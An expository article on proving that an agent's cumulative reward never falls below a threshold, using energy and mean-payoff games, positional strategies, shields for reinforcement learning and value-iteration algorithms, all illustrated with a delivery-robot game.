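# Formal runtime guarantees that an agent's cumulative reward stays above a threshold

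## The agent, its environment and the running total

A formal runtime guarantee on cumulative reward is a mathematical proof, completed before an agent starts, that the sum of its rewards and penalties will stay at or above a fixed level at every step of every run. The sum can represent charge in a battery, money in an account, free space in a network buffer, or the score a learning algorithm collects. The proof must cover unlucky runs, including those in which the environment behaves as badly as the model allows.

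Computer scientists prove such guarantees in two stages. They first model the agent and its environment as the two players of a quantitative game, which is played on a finite graph where every move carries a number. They solve the game by working out which actions in each situation let the agent keep its cumulative reward above the threshold. They then build the solution into a shield, a component that checks each action the agent proposes at run time and blocks or replaces any that would break the guarantee. The agent can be a hand-written controller or a neural network that nobody can interpret, because the proof depends only on the game and the shield.

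### A delivery robot as a game

The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) starts with a token on a directed graph. Each point of the graph is a state that belongs to one of two players, the agent or the environment. The owner of the token's current state moves it along one of the outgoing edges, called moves, to the next state. Each move has an integer weight, positive for a reward and negative for a cost. Every state has at least one outgoing move, so the game never ends. In symbols, a game is a tuple (A, B, E, w), where A and B are the sets of states owned by the agent and the environment, E is the set of moves (pairs of states), and w gives each move its weight. The players take turns, both see everything that has happened, and the game has no random element.

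The example from here on is a small game of this kind. A delivery robot stands at a dock, where it can charge or set out with a parcel. Once it is in traffic, the environment decides whether the road is clear or jammed.

| State | Who chooses | Move | Weight | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dock | agent | charge | +1 | dock |
| dock | agent | deliver | −2 | traffic |
| traffic | environment | clear road | +5 | dock |
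| traffic | environment | jam | −3 | jam |
| jam | (only one move) | get through | +4 | dock |

The weights are units of reserve. Setting out uses 2 units, and a prompt delivery adds 5. A jam uses another 3, and the late delivery then adds 4.

Every run of this game is a sequence of cycles through the dock, and there are three kinds of cycle. Charging adds 1 in one step, an average of 1 per step. A delivery on a clear road adds −2 + 5 = 3 in two steps, an average of 3/2 per step. A delivery through a jam adds −2 − 3 + 4 = −1 in three steps, an average of −1/3 per step. The best and worst cycles begin with the same action, and the environment determines which one occurs.

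### Plays, strategies and the threshold problem

A play is an infinite sequence of moves in the game. A strategy fixes a player's next move after every possible history, meaning every finite beginning of a play that ends in one of that player's states. A strategy for each player and a starting state for the token together determine exactly one play. The robot's strategy could be "always charge", or it could be "deliver, but charge twice after every jam", which requires some memory of what happened. A strategy like "always charge", whose choice depends only on the current state, is called positional. Positional strategies are enough for most of what follows.

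A payoff is a function that measures how well a play went by turning its infinite sequence of weights into a single number. The agent guarantees the value x from a given state if it has a strategy such that every play that starts there and follows this strategy has a payoff of at least x. The same strategy has to work against all behaviours of the environment, including the worst one for it. For example, a model can treat traffic as a delivery robot's opponent, even though real traffic isn't adversarial, so that the guarantee covers everything the traffic might do.

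The threshold problem is to decide whether the agent can guarantee at least a given value x from a given state. When the payoff is the long-run average reward, the robot can guarantee 1 from the dock by charging forever. It cannot guarantee more, because if the environment jams every road, no mixture of charging and delivering averages more than 1. So the answer is yes for x = 1 and no for x = 1.01, even though clear roads would allow an average of 3/2.

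When the answer is no, the environment has a reliable way of keeping the agent below x, for the payoffs used here. Bertrand and colleagues use Borel determinacy to show that the best value the agent can secure in these games equals the lowest value to which the environment can hold it. This depends on the players taking turns. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players move at once and neither has a winning strategy.

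### Ways of adding up an endless run

The weights along a play are w₀, w₁, w₂, …, and the running total after n steps is Sₙ = w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ₋₁, with S₀ = 0. On an infinite play Sₙ may not converge, so "the total reward" has no obvious meaning. The standard objectives handle this in different ways, and a play can be good under one objective but not under another.

The energy objective looks at every partial sum. It starts from a credit c, the reserve the agent has at the outset, and demands

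c + Sₙ ≥ 0 for every n ≥ 0.

The quantity c + Sₙ is the credit after n steps. If it is ever negative, the agent has lost the play, however much it earns afterwards. The idea goes back to Chakrabarti, De Alfaro and colleagues (2003), in *Resource interfaces*, who wanted to check whether the components of an embedded system would together exceed the resources available to them. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two problems: deciding whether the agent can survive with a given c (fixed initial credit), and deciding whether some finite c would suffice (unknown initial credit). The smallest c that works from a state is that state's least sufficient credit.

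Total payoff keeps the running total but looks only at its behaviour in the long run:

total payoff = lim sup Sₙ as n → ∞.

The lim sup is the highest level to which the total keeps returning, or infinity if the total grows without limit. Bertrand and colleagues use it mainly to refine the average. On a play that eventually repeats one cycle, the total payoff is finite exactly when the average weight is zero, and it then distinguishes between plays with the same average.

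That average is the mean payoff:

mean payoff = lim inf Sₙ / n as n → ∞,

where the lim inf is the lowest level to which the averages keep coming back. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1979), in *Positional Strategies for Mean Payoff Games*, gave the first full treatment. In their game one player loses the lim sup of the averages while the other wins only the lim inf, and they proved that a single number v exists that both players can secure. It therefore makes no difference to the value which of the two limits one writes into the definition.

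A much older objective makes the sum converge by shrinking later weights. For a discount factor λ between 0 and 1,

discounted sum = w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + λ³w₃ + …

Shapley introduced games of this kind, which have random moves as well as players, in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Attia and Oliu-Barton, in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, call his model the first general dynamic model of a game and credit him with proving that such games have a discounted value.

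Finally, one can fix a finite horizon N, so that only the first N steps count and the payoff is S_N. A designer might take N from the length of a mission or the expected life of a battery. An energy version requires c + Sₙ ≥ 0 for n = 0, 1, …, N. This is stricter than a condition on the final total alone, because the credit may dip below zero and recover by step N.

Here are five plays of the delivery robot, each repeating the same pattern for ever from the dock.

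| Pattern | Starting credit needed | Total payoff | Mean payoff | Discounted sum (λ = 0.9) | Total after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charge | 0 | +∞ | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| deliver, clear road | 2 | +∞ | 3/2 | 13.2 | 18 |
| deliver, jam | none suffices | −∞ | −1/3 | −5.4 | −4 |
| charge, then deliver with jam | 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| deliver with jam, then charge | 5 | 0 | 0 | −2.1 | 0 |

The last two rows contain the same moves in a different order. If the robot charges first, its running total goes 1, −1, −4, 0 and repeats; if it delivers first, the total goes −2, −5, −1, 0 and repeats. Both plays have a long-run average of zero and a total of zero after twelve steps. The energy objective depends only on the lowest point, which is −4 in the first play and −5 in the second. Total payoff distinguishes the plays by their peaks, 1 and 0, which don't show how low the total falls.

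*Average-energy games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2015) studies another measure, the long-run average of the running total. Its example is an oil accumulator that feeds a machine. The oil level must always stay between a minimum and a maximum, and a high level wears out the equipment, so the controller should keep the average level low within those limits. The first player in the paper therefore minimises. This convention varies across the literature, but in what follows the agent always maximises. For the last two rows of the table, the measure is −1 and −2.

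### A floor on the total is a starting credit

Cumulative reward never falls below −c if Sₙ ≥ −c for every n. Adding c to both sides gives c + Sₙ ≥ 0 for every n, which is the energy objective with starting credit c. Similarly, if the agent starts with R units and must never hold fewer than L, the requirement is R + Sₙ ≥ L for every n, which is the energy objective with credit R − L. For example, a robot that starts with 20 units and must keep at least 12 has a credit of 8. Each jammed delivery lowers the credit by 5 and then restores 4, so the robot can complete four jammed deliveries in a row, but the fifth takes it below 12 units.

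None of the other objectives can replace this one, though mean payoff comes closest. If the total never falls below −c, then Sₙ / n is at least −c / n, which tends to zero, so the mean payoff is at least zero. The converse is false for single plays. Suppose the robot repeats the pattern "charge, then deliver with jam", which returns to where it started every four steps, but adds one extra jammed delivery after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each extra delivery permanently lowers the total by 1, so the total eventually falls below any threshold, but the extra deliveries become so rare that the average still tends to zero. In whole games, as Anand and colleagues note in *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, asking for a mean payoff of at least zero is equivalent to asking for the energy objective with some finite, unspecified credit. The equivalence does not establish whether the agent's own credit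 is enough.

Discounting is worse because it gives late losses little weight. If the robot charges twenty times and then runs into a jam on every delivery forever, its discounted sum at λ = 0.9 is still about 8.1. But if it starts with nothing, it has 20 units after charging, and its total falls below zero on the seventeenth delivery.

The threshold of a mean-payoff question can always be moved to zero. Asking for an average of at least v is equivalent to subtracting v from every weight and asking for an average of at least zero. *Fair Quantitative Games* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses this trick throughout. With v = 1, the robot's charging move has weight 0, and its two kinds of delivery add 1 and −4 per round. The energy objective on the shifted weights requires the original total to satisfy Sₙ ≥ vn − c for every n, a floor that rises by v at each step. The existing theory can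 therefore express a requirement that the robot's total keep up with a rising floor from the start, rather than only stay above a fixed one.

### Why a high average in training gives no floor

Most learning agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which replaces the opponent with chance. The agent chooses the actions, and known probabilities determine how likely each next state is. The delivery robot example becomes an MDP once we fix the probability of a clear road, say at 0.9.

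A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action available in a state and picks an action at random according to those probabilities. For example, a robot at the dock might deliver with probability 0.7 and charge with probability 0.3.

In a model with probabilities, a guarantee can have one of three strengths. A sure guarantee holds on every possible run, however improbable. For example, the robot that always charges has a sure guarantee that its credit will not fall.

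An almost-sure guarantee holds with probability one. If roads are clear nine times in ten, the robot that always delivers almost surely has a long-run average of about 1.24, but a run in which every road is jammed is still possible, and its average is −1/3.

An expected guarantee bounds the average cumulative reward over all runs, with each run weighted by its probability. An individual run can still fall below the threshold if other runs earn enough to keep the average above it.

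Reinforcement learning aims to maximise expected cumulative reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines the learner's return as the discounted sum of its rewards and its goal as a policy that maximises the expected return. This objective does not guarantee that cumulative reward stays above a threshold, because discounting gives less weight to late losses and the expectation lets good runs offset bad ones.

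In the robot example, a learner that maximises average reward can still let the running total go negative. At a jam probability of 0.1, a delivery gains 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 on average and takes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 steps, which gives the figure of 1.24 a step. Charging yields only 1, so the learner will deliver every time. But if the robot starts with a reserve of 4, one run in ten meets a jam on the first delivery, and the credit goes from 4 to 2 to −1. A log of a thousand training deliveries, about a hundred of them jammed, would show an excellent average and no sign of this problem, because nobody stopped the robot when its total went negative. A bigger reserve makes the failure rarer but still possible. Starting from 10 units, the credit goes negative if the first seven deliveries all jam, which has a probability of one in ten million.

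A designer could penalize the agent when its cumulative reward runs low. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in the *Communications of the ACM*, lists penalties among the standard remedies but notes that even an agent that has finished exploring and acts on the best of its knowledge may still choose an unsafe action. Penalties change the agent's preferences without guaranteeing that its total stays above the threshold.

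A shield works directly on the agent's actions. Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015 for systems in general, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted it to learning agents two years later. Their shields enforce safety specifications, which are requirements whose violations always show up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired later. One of their examples is a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre. The energy objective is also of this kind, because the play is lost as soon as c + Sₙ drops below zero. Mean payoff is not, because no finite part of a play determines the long-run average. This is a good reason to state a runtime guarantee on reward as an energy objective, since a component that watches the run step by step can tell whether the guarantee still holds. The component must track the credit as well as the state, because an agent at the dock with 4 units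 in reserve should decide differently from one with 40.

To compute a shield with a sure guarantee, one turns the MDP back into a game. As the article in the *Communications of the ACM* describes, this means removing the probabilities and letting the environment choose among the outcomes they governed. The game therefore no longer distinguishes likely outcomes from unlikely ones. A jam on one road in ten and a jam on one road in a million give the same graph, weights and shield, so the shield may be far more cautious than an operator with good traffic data would like. However, its guarantee does not depend on that data. When the robot is at the dock with 4 units left, such a shield lets it charge but blocks the delivery. After one charge, at 5 units, the shield allows both.

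## Why the agent needs no memory of the past

A strategy may depend on the whole history of a play, and histories grow without limit. If a guarantee on cumulative reward required such a strategy, an engineer might be unable to store or check it. Energy and mean-payoff games avoid this problem because they are positionally determined. From every state, either the agent can meet the objective whatever the environment does, or the environment can make it fail whatever the agent does. The player who wins can do so with a positional strategy, which chooses each move from the current state alone. One such strategy works from all the states that this player wins, even against an opponent with unlimited memory.

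A positional strategy is a table that gives one action for each state in which the player chooses. The robot chooses only at the dock, so it has two positional strategies, "always charge" and "always deliver". The environment chooses only in traffic and also has two. There are always finitely many tables, so a computer can settle any threshold problem by trying them all, although much faster methods exist.

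Checking a table is easier than finding one. Fixing the agent's table removes the moves it never uses, so only the environment still has choices. The strategy guarantees a mean payoff of at least zero exactly when the environment can reach no cycle with a negative sum. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives a short proof of the underlying fact about graphs. "Always charge" passes because it leaves a single cycle, with sum +1. "Always deliver" fails because it leaves cycles with sums +3 and −1, and the second is negative. Bertrand and colleagues note that a standard algorithm finds the cycle with the lowest average in polynomial time, so someone who distrusts the program that produced a strategy can verify the strategy without repeating the search.

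A negative answer also has a certificate, namely a positional strategy for the environment, such as the "always jam" strategy that holds the robot to an average of 1.

### A finite game that stops at the first repeated state

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski used a finite game to prove positional determinacy for mean-payoff games, and Aminof and Rubin (2014), in *First Cycle Games*, generalised their method to other objectives. In the finite game, the players move the token as before, but the game stops as soon as the token returns to a state it has already visited. The payoff is the average weight of the cycle this closes, excluding the path leading into it. With m states, the game lasts at most m moves, so all its plays form a finite tree. The value v of the finite game can be computed by working backwards from the ends of the tree to the root, taking the highest value where the agent chooses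 and the lowest where the environment does.

From the dock there are only three plays. Charging closes a cycle at once, with average 1. A delivery closes a cycle with average 3/2 on a clear road and −1/3 in a jam, and the environment would choose the jam. The agent therefore charges, and the value is 1. If the token starts in traffic, there are four plays:

| Environment's move | Agent's move at the dock | Cycle that closes | Average |
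|---|---|---|---|
| clear road | charge | dock, dock | 1 |
| clear road | deliver | traffic, dock, traffic | 3/2 |
| jam | charge | dock, dock | 1 |
| jam | deliver | traffic, jam, dock, traffic | −1/3 |

If we solve the game backwards, the agent delivers after a clear road and charges after a jam. The environment chooses the jam, so the value is again 1. But the agent's choice at the dock now depends on how it got there, so solving the finite game doesn't by itself give a positional strategy.

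The infinite game has the same value as the finite one because the agent can use a good strategy for the finite game in the infinite game. It keeps a record of the path so far, and whenever a cycle closes, it cuts the cycle out and continues from the shortened record. For example, suppose the token goes from traffic to the dock on a clear road, the robot charges once, and it then delivers. The agent first cuts out the charge (sum +1). The delivery then closes the cycle from traffic to the dock and back (sum +3), even though the charge interrupted that cycle in the actual play. The sums of the two cycles add up to the total for the play, 5 + 1 − 2 = 4.

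Every cycle that the agent cuts out is one that its finite strategy allowed, so each has an average of at least v. After n steps the record holds some number r of leftover moves, and r is at most m − 1, because a longer path would repeat a state. Let W be the largest absolute weight in the game. The cut cycles contain n − r moves and contribute at least v(n − r), while the leftover moves contribute at least −rW. Hence

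Sₙ ≥ v(n − r) − rW ≥ vn − 2(m − 1)W,

since v is at most W. Dividing by n makes the last term vanish in the long run, so the mean payoff is at least v. The environment can use the same method to hold the agent to at most v.

So far the agent still needs its record of the path. To remove that need, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, and later Aminof and Rubin, move back and forth between the finite and the infinite game. One version of the argument changes the finite game at one of the agent's states, here the dock. When the token first reaches the dock, both players erase their record of the path so far, and the game ends when a state first repeats, counting from the dock. This doesn't change the game's value, because the cutting method still carries strategies over to the infinite game, where a finite beginning doesn't affect the average. But the agent now chooses at the dock at most once in each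 play, since a second visit closes a cycle. Its record is blank when it chooses, so it can make the same choice in every play. If its other moves at the dock are deleted, the agent can still guarantee everything it could before.

The agent then repeats the procedure at its next state, in the smaller graph, until it has only one move left at each of its states. These moves form a positional strategy. At the dock, with a blank record, the robot can charge for 1 or deliver for −1/3, so the procedure deletes the delivery. Applied to the environment's moves in traffic, the procedure deletes the clear road.

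### From a good average to a sufficient credit

The finite game concerns average reward, whereas keeping cumulative reward above a floor is an energy objective. The first section stated that these are equivalent: the agent can meet the energy objective starting from some finite credit exactly when it can guarantee a mean payoff of at least zero. We can prove this using positional strategies.

A floor on the total already implies an average of at least zero. For the converse, suppose the agent can guarantee such an average. Take a positional strategy that does so and delete the agent's unused moves. The environment can reach no negative cycle in what is left, because it could otherwise go round that cycle for ever and push the average below zero. Now stop any play after n steps and cut out its cycles. None of them lowers the total, and at most m − 1 other moves remain, each costing at most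 W. Therefore

Sₙ ≥ −(m − 1)W for every n,

and a credit of (m − 1)W is enough. Aminof and Rubin give the bound in this form, while Bertrand and colleagues use the slightly larger mW, the number of states times the largest weight.

This also explains why the equivalence fails for single plays. In the earlier play, where the extra jams become ever rarer, the robot sometimes charges and sometimes delivers at the same dock, which no positional strategy does.

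The robot's game has three states and a largest weight of 5, so the bounds are 10 and 15. The robot actually needs less credit: 0 at the dock, where it can charge, and 3 in traffic, where the road may jam. In other games the agent needs the full (m − 1)W, such as a corridor of m states in which every move forward has weight −W and the last state has a loop of weight 0. In any game, if a credit of mW is not enough, no larger credit will be.

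The environment then has a positional strategy that leaves only negative cycles. With integer weights, each cycle loses at least 1 unit in at most m moves, so a starting credit of c runs out after at most m(c + (m − 1)W) + m steps. If the charger breaks and the robot has to keep delivering forever, its guaranteed average drops to −1/3. If it starts with 100 units and the roads always jam, its credit goes negative at step 290, within the formula's limit of 333.

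The strategy with the best average doesn't always need the least credit. Suppose the robot could use 4 units to drive to a fast charger and then gain 3 units per step forever. Its best guaranteed average would rise from 1 to 3, but it could not make the trip with fewer than 4 units.

There is a positional strategy that needs only the least sufficient credit. Let ℓ(s) be the least sufficient credit of state s. An agent in s with exactly ℓ(s) units has a winning strategy, whose next move has some weight w and leads to some state t. The remaining credit must be sufficient in t, so ℓ(t) ≤ ℓ(s) + w. The positional strategy makes this move whenever the agent is in s. Every move of the environment satisfies the same inequality, since otherwise ℓ(s) would not be sufficient. If the agent starts in s with at least ℓ(s) units, its credit therefore never falls below the least sufficient credit of its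 current state, which is always at least zero.

### Which payoffs allow it

*Games where you can play optimally without any memory* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2005) gives the exact condition under which both players have optimal positional strategies in every finite game. The condition concerns preference relations, which rank infinite sequences of weights from worse to better. Any payoff gives such a ranking. The agent's ranking and the environment's, which is its reverse, must both be monotone and selective.

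Monotony means that the past cannot reverse a preference between two sets of possible futures. If the agent strictly prefers the best future in N to the best future in M after one beginning, then N must be at least as good as M after every other beginning. The highest average reached during the play is a payoff that lacks this property. After the weights 0, 0, 0, 0, an endless run of 1s is better than a 2 followed by zeros, because the 2 lifts the average only to 2/5. After 1, 1, 1, 1, the 2 lifts the average to 6/5 and becomes the better choice, so the agent would have to remember which beginning it had.

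Selectivity means that the agent gains nothing by switching between behaviours. Suppose it returns to the same state again and again, and each time follows either a loop from a set M or a loop from a set N, or leaves for good along a path from a set K. Writing x for the beginning, [L] for the infinite sequences whose finite beginnings all begin some sequence in L, and a star for any number of repetitions, the condition reads

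[x(M ∪ N)\*K] ⊑ [xM\*] ∪ [xN\*] ∪ [xK],

where ⊑ means that the best sequence on the right is at least as good as any on the left. The sets M, N and K range over those that a finite automaton can recognise, and the same holds for monotony. A payoff of 1 for seeing both weight 0 and weight 1 infinitely often, and of 0 otherwise, is not selective, because an agent with a loop for each weight has to alternate between them.

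Four of the objectives from the first section meet the criterion. Gimbert and Zielonka name mean payoff and discounted sums among the classic payoffs with optimal positional strategies, and Randour's *Games where you can play optimally with finite memory* also lists energy and total payoff. In most of these cases, it is easy to see why the past cannot reverse the order of two futures. A finite beginning has no effect on a mean payoff. It shifts all discounted sums by the same amount and shrinks the differences between them by the same factor. Under the energy objective, an early low point can at most make two futures equally demanding.

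A fixed horizon fails the test. Suppose the robot could sell itself at the dock for 10 units and earn nothing afterwards. Over 12 steps, its best plan is to charge eleven times and then sell, which yields 21. Always charging yields 12, and selling immediately yields 10. To follow the best plan, the robot has to know how many steps remain. A designer can restore positional play by including the step count in the state, but this makes the graph larger.

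Gimbert and Zielonka prove their theorem by induction on the number of moves minus the number of states. They take a state in which the agent has several moves and split these moves into two groups. Each group gives a smaller game, which has optimal positional strategies by induction. By monotony, one group is at least as good as the other whatever came before, so the agent always plays its optimal strategy from that group's game. The environment remembers only which group the agent used last, and plays its own optimal strategy from the corresponding game. By selectivity, the agent cannot do better against this strategy by switching groups, so its positional strategy is optimal in the full game.

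A corollary is easier to use than the theorem. If each player has optimal positional strategies in all finite games where that player makes every choice, then both players have them in all two-player games. For mean payoff, an agent that makes every choice goes to the cycle with the best average and stays there, and an environment that makes every choice does the same with the worst cycle. Positional determinacy then follows without using a first-cycle game.

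Aminof and Rubin offer another quick test for win-or-lose objectives that depend on cycles. Positional strategies suffice if a good cycle stays good whichever state one starts from, joining two good cycles gives a good sequence, and joining two bad ones gives a bad sequence. A play made only of good cycles must also win, and one made only of bad cycles must lose. The energy objective passes the test, given a large enough credit, when the good cycles are those with a non-negative sum. The argument fails without the conditions on joining cycles, and Aminof and Rubin used a four-state game to correct an earlier paper that had left them out. In that game the agent wins if the first cycle has even length. The environment takes either a direct road or a detour one step longer, and the agent must remember which route the environment took to make the matching choice on the way back.

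Another reason the agent needs no memory is that the path into the cycle doesn't count. *Lasso Games* (Żyndul, 2026) studies the finite game whose payoff is the average over the entire play, including this path. Positional strategies no longer suffice, the agent may need an exponential amount of memory, and the threshold problem becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In the proof, the two players set the variables of a logical formula to true or false by choosing which states to visit. Later, moving to a visited state ends the play at once, while moving to an unvisited one leads to a further loss of 1, so the outcome depends on all their earlier choices.

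Even when moves have random outcomes, both players still have optimal positional strategies, which need no memory, for mean payoff and discounted sums, as Zwick (2026) notes in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games*. Memory can become necessary when there are several resources, as Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012) show in *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games*. It can also become necessary when resource stores are capped or information is hidden.

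### Infinite graphs

These results on mean payoff assume finitely many states. The survey *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that an agent may need unlimited memory on infinite graphs. For example, suppose a dock has infinitely many round trips, where trip k takes k steps and loses 1 unit. A positional strategy repeats one trip forever, so it has a negative average of −1/k. An agent that makes every trip once, in order of length, has lost k units after k trips and about k²/2 steps, so its average tends to zero. Its total still falls without limit, so no finite credit is enough, and the equivalence between energy and mean payoff also fails.

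Gimbert and Zielonka report a result by Colcombet and Niwiński that, among win-or-lose objectives that do not depend on any finite beginning of the play, only parity objectives give both players positional strategies on all infinite graphs. In a parity game, every move carries a whole number, and the agent wins if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

The agent, though, needs no memory for the energy objective even on infinite graphs, because the argument with ℓ(s) relies only on the fact that any non-empty set of whole-number credits has a smallest member. Ohlmann (2022) generalised this kind of argument in *Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs*, using well-monotone graphs. The states of such a graph are ordered so that every non-empty set has a least member, and every move remains available from any higher starting state and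 to any lower target. For energy, the states are the credits 0, 1, 2, …, and a move of weight w leads from credit c to every credit up to c + w. Suppose a payoff has a neutral weight, one that can appear anywhere without effect, as 0 can here. Then one player can always play positionally exactly when there are well-monotone graphs large enough to represent every graph on which the objective holds. This characterisation covers one player at a time, which is the relevant case for an agent that needs a guarantee.

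### Permitting more than one way to win

A positional strategy is enough to win, but a designer who wants to leave the agent as much freedom as possible needs a rule that also depends on the credit. "Always charge" keeps the robot safe whatever its starting credit, but the robot never delivers a parcel. The only other rule based on the state alone always permits deliveries at the dock, and repeated jams can then exhaust any credit. The shield from the first section applies the most permissive rule, which always allows charging and allows delivery when the credit is at least 5 units. Starting with 20 units, the robot can make sixteen deliveries in a row even if every road is jammed, and it must charge only when its credit falls to 4.

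The rule needs only the current state and credit, because if two histories end in the same state with the same credit, exactly the same continuations keep the credit non-negative. Lemke and Bisping (2025), in *Galois Energy Games*, prove that strategies based on position and energy level suffice in a broad class of games where the agent must reach a goal before its resources run out. In their example, a researcher fetching espresso for a colleague can use a short cut past the office of the department head, who may take a cup. He should avoid the short cut if he has one cup, but can safely use it if he has ten. The reserve can therefore determine which moves win in these games, whereas if the agent must only keep a single resource from ever falling below a floor, the reserve just determines how many moves are safe besides the one that needs the least credit.

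A rule that never excludes a winning strategy cannot guarantee a mean-payoff objective. At any visit to the dock, the robot could deliver once more, suffer a jam, and then charge forever with an average of 1. The rule could therefore never block a delivery, and a robot that kept delivering and met a jam every time would pass every check while its average fell to −1/3.

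## Computing the least sufficient credit, and how hard it is

A rule that leaves the robot as much freedom as possible compares the robot's credit with one number for each action, 0 for charging and 5 for delivering. In a larger game, a designer needs a method for computing these numbers. Trying every positional strategy takes too long, because an agent with two moves in each of 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Games* (Brim, Chaloupka and colleagues, 2011) gives a better method, value iteration for energy games, which computes the least sufficient credit of every state at once.

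### Raising the estimates until they suffice

Value iteration keeps an estimate f(s) of the credit needed in each state s, and starts with f(s) = 0 everywhere. Suppose a move of weight w leads from s to t. To arrive with f(t) units, the agent needs f(t) − w before the move, or 0 if that number is negative. The algorithm therefore repeats two kinds of update:

- In a state of the agent, f(s) becomes the minimum of max(0, f(t) − w) over all moves from s, because the agent can choose the move that needs the least credit.
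- In a state of the environment, f(s) becomes the maximum of the same expression, because the agent must be ready for every move.

If an estimate rises above a fixed bound M, the algorithm sets it to infinity, which means that no credit is enough. The algorithm stops when no update changes any estimate.

M is the sum, over all states, of the largest loss of reward on any single move out of that state (0 if no move loses reward). This is enough because the path that remains after cutting out the cycles, as in the previous section, leaves each state at most once and so loses at most M. The robot loses at most 2 at the dock, 3 in traffic and 0 in the jam, so M = 5, compared with 10 from the general bound (m − 1)W.

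In the robot's game, the first update of traffic raises its estimate to 3, because a jam subtracts 3 from the reward. At the dock, charging needs max(0, 0 − 1) = 0 and delivering needs 3 + 2 = 5, so the dock's estimate, the smaller of the two, stays at 0. The jam state also stays at 0, because getting through adds 4. Nothing changes after that, so the least sufficient credits are 0 at the dock, 3 in traffic and 0 in the jam. For the two actions at the dock, the least sufficient credits are 0 for charging and 5 for delivering.

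If all states update at the same time, the estimate at each state after k rounds is the credit the agent needs to survive k steps from there. Suppose the charger breaks and the robot can only deliver. Over the first five rounds, the estimate at the dock is 2, 5, 5, 5, 6, because the robot loses 2 units, loses 3, recovers 4, and then loses 2 and 3 again. Since 6 exceeds M, the estimate becomes infinite, and the estimates at the other two states then become infinite too.

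Each final estimate f(s) equals the least sufficient credit ℓ(s). No update can lift an estimate above ℓ, because the estimates start at or below ℓ and ℓ itself satisfies the update rule. Once the estimates have settled, f(t) ≤ f(s) + w holds for at least one of the agent's moves in each of its states and for all of the environment's moves. By the previous section's argument for ℓ, an agent that starts with f(s) units and follows those moves never runs out, so f(s) can't be below ℓ(s).

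### Why large weights slow it down

Brim and colleagues keep a list of the states whose estimates are too low and update only those. Each time f(s) rises, the algorithm checks the moves out of s to compute the new estimate and the moves into s to find other states that now need an update. An estimate can rise at most M + 1 times. Each move leaves one state and enters one, so the total work for a game with q moves is at most proportional to qM. Since M is at most mW, the running time is O(mqW).

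The factor W is a problem because a computer stores a weight as a string of digits, so one more digit hardly lengthens the input but makes the bound ten times larger. The running time is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in the magnitude of the weights but exponential in their number of digits.

This behaviour occurs when a cycle drains slowly. Suppose the charger at the dock is broken, but the robot can drive to another charger across town, using 1,000,000 units, and then stay there, gaining 1 unit per step. Delivering through jams loses 1 unit per round trip. The estimate at the dock goes 2, 5, 6, 7 and so on, rising by 1 for each round trip, until it reaches 1,000,000 and the drive across town becomes the option that needs less credit. The algorithm needs about three million updates to solve this four-state game.

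States that the agent cannot save cause the same trouble, because their estimates must rise to M. Ohlmann (2021) showed in *The GKK Algorithm is the Fastest over Simple Mean-Payoff Games* that an algorithm published by Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan in 1988 avoids this when no cycle has sum zero. Its number of rounds depends on W and on the largest finite credit each player needs, where the environment's credit comes from the mirror image of the game. In Ohlmann's example with six states, these three numbers add up to 17, while mW is 48.

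Brim and colleagues also describe a more direct method, which is to build a larger graph with a copy of each state for every possible credit up to M and solve an ordinary safety game on it. In a safety game, the agent only has to avoid forbidden states. This method takes about as long as value iteration, but for the game with the charger across town it would need about four million copies, while value iteration stores four estimates.

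A designer can shrink the weights by measuring in coarser units, as long as every loss rounds up and every reward rounds down. The rounded game is then never easier for the agent than the real one, so a credit that suffices in the rounded game also suffices in the real one. If the delivery robot counts in units of 2, a jam takes 2 coarse units instead of 1.5, and delivering appears to need 6 original units instead of 5. The reward for charging rounds down to zero, so the robot may appear unable to recover in the rounded game even though it can in the real one.

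Shrinking the weights without changing who wins is harder. A positional strategy wins or loses according to the signs of the cycles it leaves, so smaller weights preserve the winner if every cycle keeps its sign. Loho, Maat and Skomra (2025), in *Cycle Patterns and Mean Payoff Games*, proved that some graphs need very large weights to produce the right signs. They also point out that pseudo-polynomial algorithms solve games in polynomial time when the weights are at most polynomial in the size of the graph. Hard games must therefore have very large weights that cannot be reduced to polynomial size in this way.

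Testing for a precise average can produce large weights even in small games. To test whether the robot can guarantee an average of 1.01, one subtracts 1.01 from every weight and multiplies by 100 to get whole numbers. Charging then has weight −1, and M is 702. The estimate at the dock rises by 1 at a time and becomes infinite at the 703rd update, which confirms that the robot cannot guarantee this average. For 1.0001, the same test takes 70,003 updates at the dock.

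Finding the best guaranteed average requires several such tests. This average is the average of some cycle with at most m moves, so it is a fraction whose denominator is at most m, and binary search will find it. Brim and colleagues bound the whole search at O(m²qW(log m + log W)).

### Short proofs for both answers

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem, but a computer can check an answer in polynomial time if it is given the winner's positional strategy. It does this by searching for cycles of the wrong sign, as the previous section explained. The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, the classes of problems whose positive and negative answers, respectively, have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The same is true of deciding whether a given credit is enough, because both players also have optimal positional strategies for the lowest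 point of the total, as Cadilhac, Casares and Ohlmann note in *Fast value iteration* (2025).

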